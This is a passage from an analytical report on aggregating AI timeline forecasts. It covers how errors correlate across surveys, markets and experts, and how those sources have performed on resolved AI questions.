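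With more than two actions, the robust strategy can use several sources, each for the comparison it is best at. de Oliveira and colleagues add a second treatment that suits flu patients. Using cough to decide on the first treatment and fever to decide on the second guarantees 17, compared with 15 from either symptom alone. When there are two possible states, the strategy needs at most one fewer source than there are actions. A government choosing between no preparation, slow preparation and urgent preparation for AGI by a given date would therefore need at most two sources, perhaps a market for one comparison and an expert panel for the other. It would still have to know how reliable each source is on its own, which is also uncertain for AI milestones.

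## Why AI surveys and markets err together, and how to estimate the correlation

All the weighting formulas need a value for ρ, the correlation between two sources' errors. Few AI questions have resolved, so it helps to know where the correlation comes from. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's estimate as a weighted average of pieces of evidence, called cues, plus random noise. The correlation between two experts then depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the experts' weights are, and how noisy the experts' estimates are. The correlation among the cues usually matters most.

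Suppose two forecasters use the same four pieces of evidence about AI but rank them in opposite orders. One gives them weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the other 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Without any noise, their forecasts have a correlation of 0.67 if the pieces of evidence are unrelated, and 0.92 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Disagreeing about which evidence matters most therefore doesn't make forecasters independent.

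Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy baseball players, who estimated the value of professional players from four or five statistics. Across four groups, the model predicted average correlations of 0.60 to 0.92, and the actual averages were 0.61 to 0.88.

### The same published evidence

AI forecasters have few good cues, and several of the most influential come from METR. Its best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) calls the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. All three forecasters are part of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model originally relied on time horizons. By August they had added two alternatives, coding speedups and company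 revenue, partly because, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains, nobody knows what time horizon a fully automated coder would have.

A change in METR's measurements shifts every forecast that relies on them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and revised 53 of the existing ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new results, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, compared with METR's original estimate of 7 months. Getting from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years at the old rate and 2.2 at the new one. Everyone who extrapolates the trend therefore forecasts a one-month horizon about two years earlier, whether or not the new rate is right.

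METR's November estimate that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before has had even more influence, though less public evidence supports it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Outside forecasters can't check the redacted evidence, so they would all inherit any mistake in the estimate.

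The mistake could also grow as forecasters reason from it. A simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) takes the speedup in researchers' labor to be the square of the speedup in software progress, so overestimating the software speedup by 20% means overestimating the labor speedup by 44%. Forecasters may also have to rely on less reliable measurements in future, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

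Even people who don't follow AI research may have used the November estimate, because Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported it to a general audience the day METR published it.

### Forecasters who read one another

Forecasters also treat each other's forecasts as evidence. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post about the METR report. Four days later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published a forecast that drew on a model by another forecaster, Tom Davidson. Survey respondents do this too. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience will exist. Some gave other experts' AI timelines as a reason for their answers, and one cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

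*Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2026) models how contact between experts affects the average of their forecasts. Each expert starts with an equally good forecast, averages it with their contacts' forecasts, and reports the result. Someone who doesn't know who talked to whom then averages the reports. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the final average is as accurate as it would have been without contact, because every original forecast still gets equal weight.

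The result is worse if everyone talks only to one central expert. Each of the others reports the midpoint between their own forecast and the central one, so the central expert's original forecast gets about half the total weight. With 100 experts whose original errors have a correlation of 0.2, this raises the variance of the average by 91% and cuts the effective number of sources from 4.8 to 2.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises by only 23.5%, because the experts had less separate information to lose. A famous forecaster whom everyone else reads is in much the same position as the central expert.

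The evenly connected case also shows why ρ alone doesn't measure how much contact between experts has reduced the accuracy of their average. If every expert hears all the others and reports the group's average, the reports are identical and their errors are perfectly correlated. The average is still as accurate as before, because each expert's own error variance has fallen.

### The same people, and similar people

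Some people contribute to several sources. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on Kinniment and colleagues' report, has also published his own AGI forecasts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a METR researcher's timelines model, a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's. METR therefore also shares some methods with the forecasters who use its evidence.

When two groups are large, overlapping membership can add little to the correlation between their average errors. Suppose two surveys each average the answers of 100 people, 20 of whom took both. If individuals' errors are independent, the errors of the two averages have a correlation of 0.2. But if any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, whichever survey they took, the correlation between the averages' errors is 0.97, and it would still be 0.96 if nobody had taken both. Averaging leaves mainly the errors people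 share, so two large groups can be wrong by almost the same amount even when their members' individual errors are quite different.

Different sources also attract similar people. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds plausible or important. The answers depended heavily on who was asked. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was 50% among AI research and policy experts but 15% among professional forecasters, although only seven forecasters took part.

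Selection increases the correlation as well as the shared bias when enthusiasm distorts some forecasts more than others, for example if it distorts forecasts about robots more than forecasts about mathematics.

### Surprises that nobody had evidence for

Even forecasters who had never met or read the same report would err together when something unexpected happened. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's November report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model.

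Suppose two forecasters each have a typical error of four years from surprises that affect everyone and three years from private mistakes. The correlation between their errors is $4^2/(4^2+3^2)$, or 0.64. If both halve their private mistakes, the correlation rises to 0.88, even though both forecasts have improved. A high correlation isn't necessarily a sign of copying or poor judgment.

### How timelines moved together from 2023 to 2026

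Published AI timelines have often changed direction at about the same time. The individual forecasters in this table are well-known people who published at least two forecasts using roughly similar definitions of AGI.

| Period | Change |
|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier |
| 2023 and 2024 | Most individual forecasters moved earlier |
| 2025 | Metaculus and several individual forecasters moved later |
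| January to April 2026 | Every individual forecaster who made a revision moved earlier |
| August 2026 | The AI Futures Project moved slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Many forecasters moved earlier after METR's report |

Kokotajlo and Lifland define an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included METR's revised time horizons and faster progress than they had expected.

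The November revisions were larger. The members of the AI Futures Project now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he updated strongly towards shorter timelines. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many skeptics remain. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

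The AI Futures Project checked its new forecast with several methods. Extrapolating AI's research taste (its judgment about which experiments to run) gave July or September 2027. Other simple models gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028, and the project's main model gave February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that matched METR's estimate. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so although the dates seem to agree, one error could shift several of them.

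Changes in a crowd's forecast are harder to interpret than changes in one person's. If cautious forecasters lose interest and enthusiasts join, the crowd's median date moves earlier even though nobody has changed their mind. Two platforms that attract the same newcomers would then appear to be responding to the same evidence.

### Agreement between forecasts and correlation between errors

Forecasters who move together may simply be updating correctly. Davidson reasons that, if METR is right, AI already speeds up research more and is improving faster than he had realized, so full automation must be closer than he thought. Anyone who held similar views and trusted the report should have moved in the same direction.

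Suppose two sources predict 2035 and 2037 for a milestone that arrives in 2030. An accurate report then moves both forecasts four years earlier, to 2031 and 2033, making both more accurate. Accurate news coverage can even reduce the correlation between their errors, while a misleading report would raise it. In the earlier example, with typical errors of four years from surprises and three from private mistakes, evidence that halves the variance due to surprises lowers ρ from 0.64 to 0.47.

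Mowshowitz thinks many people should have revised their timelines months before the METR report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described similar acceleration. If he is right, the forecasters shared the error of reacting too slowly, and their joint revision in November reduced it. He also worries that some people have now revised too far.

Forecasts can agree closely even when their errors offset each other, as in this invented example:

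| | First milestone | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until it happens | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Anna's forecast | 3 | 5 | 13 | 19 |
| Ben's forecast | 1 | 7 | 11 | 21 |

Anna's and Ben's forecasts have a correlation of 0.97, because both know which milestones are near and which are distant. But their errors have a correlation of −1, and the average of their forecasts is right every time. If Ben instead always gave a date five years later than Anna's, they would never agree, but their errors would be perfectly correlated.

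Broomell and Budescu separate agreement from accuracy with a partial correlation, which removes the part of two experts' agreement that comes from both following the truth. If the experts' estimates have a correlation $r$ with each other and each has a correlation $v$ with the outcome, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{r - v^2}{1 - v^2}$$

For $r = 0.8$, this is 0.44 if the experts are fairly accurate ($v = 0.8$) and 0.73 if they are less accurate ($v = 0.5$). It is not quite the correlation between their errors, but it shows how misleading raw agreement can be.

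### Estimating ρ from resolved questions

An analyst can estimate ρ from resolved questions that both sources answered at the same time. If the survey were from January and the market price from June, the traders would have five months of extra news. The analyst then calculates each source's errors and puts them on a common scale, since a two-year miss is a larger error for a milestone expected next year than for one expected in 2045. One way is to divide each error by the typical miss for forecasts made that far ahead. The last step is to subtract each source's average error, report it separately as the bias, and correlate what remains.

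Here is the calculation for five invented milestones:

| Typical miss | Market's error | Survey's error | Market, scaled | Survey, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +1 | +4 | +1 | +4 |
| 1 year | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 years | +4 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 years | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 years | +12 | +12 | +3 | +3 |

The scaled errors average +1 for the market and +2 for the survey. Subtracting these biases gives a correlation of 0.50. Without that subtraction, the correlation would be 0.71. If the biases were subtracted but the errors weren't scaled, it would be 0.93, mostly because of the last milestone.

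The choice of questions can also distort the result. A question about a date resolves only when the milestone arrives, so the record so far contains too many milestones that came early, for which most forecasts were too late. Questions with fixed deadlines avoid this because they resolve even if nothing happens. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, for which it is better to compare the sources' log-odds separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

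### How little twenty questions reveal

A correlation from a small sample is very imprecise. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts an estimate $r$ from $n$ questions to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Take 1.96 standard errors on either side of $z$ and convert the ends back to correlations. For $r = 0.6$, the results are:

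| Resolved questions | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

With 20 questions, the interval for the correlation is so wide that five equally good sources could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.2 to 2.7 independent ones. For the earlier market and survey, with typical errors of four and five years respectively, the survey's best weight ranges from about a third at the low end of the interval to slightly below zero at the high end.

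Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the questions are independent. If one strong new model settles six questions in the same month, those six outcomes provide little more information than one would. Twenty AI questions that carry as much information as ten independent ones would give the interval in the top row.

The correlation is much easier to measure where test items are plentiful. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models as judges on about 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, with a narrow 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent.

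### Dependence in structured expert studies

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, looked for dependence between experts' errors in 28 panels run by Delft University of Technology. The panels covered subjects such as pollution, engineering and property rents, and all included questions whose answers the researchers knew. For each of these questions, Kallen and Cooke recorded only whether each expert's median estimate was too high or too low. They then compared the patterns of highs and lows across experts with patterns simulated for experts who erred independently.

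Eight experts on how pollutants disperse answered 23 questions. They were all too low on eight of them and all too high on two. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all eight to be too low on less than one question, given how often each expert was too low. The correlation between two experts' errors, counting only whether each was too high or too low, averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 across pairs. Among five investment managers forecasting office rents, the average was 0.32.

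Kallen and Cooke rejected independence at the 5% level in about half of the panels, which they thought might be weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But the result depended heavily on the number of questions. Among the 26 panels with a reported test result, they rejected independence in 11 of the 12 that had at least 15 questions with known answers, but in only one of the 14 that had fewer. Most of the smaller panels probably had too little data to reveal the dependence, so finding no significant correlation in a test on a dozen resolved AI questions would not be good evidence that the sources are independent.

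Estimating the correlation doesn't guarantee a good combined forecast. When Kallen and Cooke used the average correlation of 0.55 in a copula model for the dispersion panel, the combined forecast scored 0.0001 for calibration, compared with 0.15 for equal weights (higher is better). The model treated all pairs of experts as equally dependent, which they clearly weren't, and a single expert who gave a value almost no probability could nearly rule it out for the whole group.

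### Borrowing a value or trying several

If too few AI questions have resolved to estimate the correlation, a forecaster can start from correlations in other fields. Broomell and Budescu list an average of 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff forecasting advertising sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and 0.82 to 0.96 for Clemen and Winkler's economic models. Some of these may be correlations between forecasts rather than between their errors, which would make them too high for this purpose.

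The Delft figures ignore the size of the errors, so they need converting before they can be compared with ordinary correlations. If errors are normal and equally likely to be high or low, a correlation of $s$ between the highs and lows corresponds to an ordinary correlation of $\sin(\pi s/2)$. The Delft figures of 0.55 and 0.32 therefore become 0.76 and 0.48.

An error correlation of 0.7 seems a reasonable starting point for two AI surveys, or for a survey and a market, but the right value could easily be higher. Most figures from other fields describe pairs of individuals, and the averages of large groups can be much more correlated than their members are.

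A forecaster can combine this prior with whatever AI data exist. Suppose the prior is centered on a correlation of 0.7, with a 95% range of about 0.27 to 0.90, and 20 resolved questions give an estimate of 0.6. Weighting the two by their precision on Fisher's scale gives 0.64, with a 95% range of 0.37 to 0.81. Including the prior mainly rules out low correlations.

Adjusting for the correlation by intuition is a poor substitute for estimating it. *Majority rules*, a review of research on how people combine opinions, found that people consistently fail to allow for correlation between their sources. They failed even in an experiment where researchers told them that the forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8.

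Repeating the calculation with several values of ρ is safer. In the earlier market and survey example, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the combined date earlier by less than two years and increases its typical error from 3.4 to 4 years. Someone whose plans would be the same in either case doesn't need a better estimate of the correlation.

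## How surveys, superforecasters and markets have done on resolved AI questions

More than 150 AI questions have resolved on Metaculus alone. They are mostly about topics such as benchmark scores, company finances and computer hardware, and none shows when AGI will arrive. But they are still the best evidence of which way AI forecasters tend to err and whether their errors are correlated.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

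The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on those 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public was far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

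The specialists did better on AI. The next table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exams up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
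| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, and the superforecasters were further off on all four.

On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Specialists in each field expected their own technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made the specialists more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Weighting the two groups by their overall scores would give them equal weight on AI, which the four AI outcomes don't support.

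But the experts' advantage may rest on very few people. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the institute, reports that only five AI specialists answered the question about AGI and nine answered the one about the date of advanced AI. If similarly few answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusually bullish specialists could have shifted the group's median a lot.

The tournament also offers some support for combining forecasts. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Individuals did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The medians may have beaten the first but did not beat the second. Many of the questions were easy for the algorithms because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly,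 but predicting no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

### LEAP forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but the table shows some that we can already judge, at least partly. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) consists of difficult programming problems.

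| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

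The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, and AI passed that level about four years early. Todd, a panel member, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of his colleagues did, but the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

The programming result is less impressive than it looks. The 33% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one quarter's set of problems. A commenter there points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% meant solving about two. A model that can solve a third of such problems in general would typically score anywhere from 21% to 45% on a set that small. The question also counts the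 best score on any set, which favors lucky results. Still, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which is too far above 14% for luck to be a likely explanation.

The forecasts for METR's time horizon have a simpler explanation, which is that the experts' median matches METR's older, slower trend, though the panelists may not have calculated it that way. The best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. If it doubled every seven months, as in METR's original estimate, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, exactly the experts' median. If it doubled every 3.5 months, as results from recent models suggested, it would reach almost eight hours. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

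Todd describes making the same kind of mistake. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or fall back to the old one, so he often forecast something halfway between them, but AI stayed on the faster trend. He also thought about benchmark gains in percentage points when he should have thought in doublings. A rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

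Smaller errors were also underestimates. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters were right, however, not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most over the past 18 months, while experts did somewhat better. That ordering doesn't hold on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. The public's median was 2037.

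LEAP's record so far also overstates how much the panelists underestimated AI progress, because a forecast of 75% by 2030 can be proved too low in 2026 but can't be proved too high until 2030.

### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

Four groups of forecasters have predicted when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though the result has not yet been formally validated.

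| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | 27% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |

The questions differ in difficulty. ESPAI's covered unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one, which is easier than solving one alone. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. It had only 17 forecasters, and it would be unfair to count its median as a nine-year miss, because it could prove accurate if the journals are slow enough.

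LEAP's experts were closer than the ESPAI respondents. Their 20% figure for 2030 comes from Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Drawing a straight line between that and their 60% for 2040 puts the median at about 2037. If September's solution stands, that median was roughly 11 years late, compared with 28 for ESPAI. An 11-year error is still large for a forecast made one year before the event. If the 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, the experts gave about a 4% chance of a solution within the first year.

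The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%, so some people were much closer than the median. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted in 2025 what AI would do in mathematics.

### The AI 2025 survey

The main counterexample to the pattern of underestimation is a survey organized by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

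The respondents were not typical experts. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most found the survey through the organizers' newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, while the forecast from researchers in the 2023 ESPAI was 2047.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Individuals' 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
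|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
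| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the median forecaster predicted an average of about 90% of the improvement that occurred, which was far more accurate than LEAP's panelists were on the same kind of question. The forecasters overestimated public attention and greatly underestimated revenue.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said that it scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The median of all the responses together was 40%. If the survey had closed in mid-December, forecasters would again have appeared to badly underestimate AI.

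The revenue forecasts show how a survey can create a correlated error. The organizers gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing a good part of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap came from growth that hardly anyone expected. Revenue rose almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents were extrapolating from twofold or threefold growth.

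The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three decisions by one company are a tiny sample.

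Being right about AI in 2025 doesn't show that a forecaster is right about AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner, and slightly better by an amount that could be chance. Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about how much the benchmarks matter. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result in its tournament, where participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the long-term future was.

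AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated the survey for 2026. It closed on January 25, but its questions are about the end of the year, so it has no final score yet.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Prominent people have often predicted more than AI delivered. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. Five had been settled by September, and four of those were wrong. The wrong ones include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, which the tournament's superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

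The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably more extreme than the same people's ordinary views. It also counts a prediction that something will happen by 2025 as correct if it happens two years earlier. A list of such predictions can therefore show only errors where people expected events too soon, just as a list of LEAP questions that resolved early mostly shows errors where people expected them too late.

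Todd rates the heads of AI companies more highly. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18, so their predictions were too fast, but their error was smaller than that of most surveys. He also judges that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely rapid AI progress. However, its revenue forecast for September 2026 was too low, at $38 billion for the leading company compared with around $65 billion for Anthropic.

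Other forecasters who expected fast AI progress also underestimated revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI 2025 survey, reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark progress and greatly underestimated revenue. Three members of the AI Futures Project who agreed to be named finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did worst, relative to other participants, on benchmarks where they had expected too much progress.

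### Metaculus and the prediction markets

The largest record of crowd forecasts on AI is older and comes from Metaculus, which in 2023 scored all its resolved AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numerical ones. It compared the Community Prediction with the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then makes the combined forecast more extreme. Metaculus scored the numerical questions with CRPS, which averages the Brier score over every possible cutoff, so lower is again better.

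| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Critics had called the yes-or-no forecasts close to chance. Metaculus replied that their score of 0.207 may reflect hard questions rather than bad forecasts. It simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities, and that crowd scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to prove whether the crowd was calibrated.

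The weighted and extremized version did better on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on numerical ones. One of the analysts explained in a comment that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that extremizing increased this overconfidence. Extremizing AI forecasts could therefore make predicted dates less accurate, even though it helps on yes-or-no questions.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines whether forecasts were too high or too low. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, commissioned 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no sign of bias overall. Correcting every forecast by the average error would therefore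 have left both errors in place.

Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI. The hardware questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Forecasts of economic indicators were also slightly too high, though not by enough to rule out chance. Later revenue forecasts were too low, so a correction estimated from questions that resolved before 2023 would have made them worse.

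An even earlier record, now mostly of historical interest, dates from 2021, when machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks from the forecasting platform Hypermind. He recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* that the first year's results were in the far upper tail of the forecasts and also surprised experts he spoke to.

There is much less evidence for real-money markets. *The knowability of the future* (2026) covers about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and finds that events happened about as often overall as the prices implied. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* adds that prices were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Good overall calibration is weak evidence about AI contracts, because if they made up 1% of the total and were priced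 20 cents too high, they would raise the average price by only a fifth of a cent.

Separate scores for AI contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold are hard to find, but two contracts on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 can be scored by hand. They traded at 24 and 27 cents, and OpenAI made no such announcement, so their Brier scores are 0.06 and 0.07. Those are good scores, but "no" would have been the likely result even if the true chance of an announcement was 25%. The two contracts can't show whether traders are too bullish about AI, because both depend on the same single outcome.

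### How much of the error was shared

Experts and superforecasters answered the same AI questions at the same time in the 2022 tournament, so their errors can be roughly split into shared and separate parts. If each percentage in the tournament's table is the chance a group gave to results at least as good as the actual ones, and the forecasts follow a normal curve, then a probability of 9.3% puts the outcome 1.3 standard deviations above the center of the forecast. Over the four AI outcomes, the experts missed by an average of 0.75 standard deviations and the superforecasters by 1.4. On these assumptions, a little over half of the superforecasters' error was shared with the experts, and the rest was their own.

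Both groups also did worst on the olympiad and best on QuALITY. After subtracting each group's average error, the correlation between their errors is 0.98. With only four questions, the 95% interval runs from 0.25 to almost 1, so this is weak evidence that the correlation is high and slightly better evidence that the errors aren't independent.

Not everyone underestimates benchmark progress. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey, who followed AI closely and expected HLMI soon, made only a small error on average, while the LEAP panelists who forecast FrontierMath months later were much too low. This part of the error seems specific to the kinds of people who answer the big surveys, including superforecasters. People combine those surveys more often than any other sources, and an average of ESPAI and LEAP would keep most of the error. Adding a forecast from people like the AI 2025 respondents would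 probably offset some of it, although they too would have been 30 points too low on FrontierMath without a well-timed announcement.

Revenue is the best candidate for a bias that nearly everyone shared. The AI 2025 respondents, Cotra, LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027* all underestimated it, although they disagreed about almost everything else. Todd may turn out to be an exception, since his median for the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

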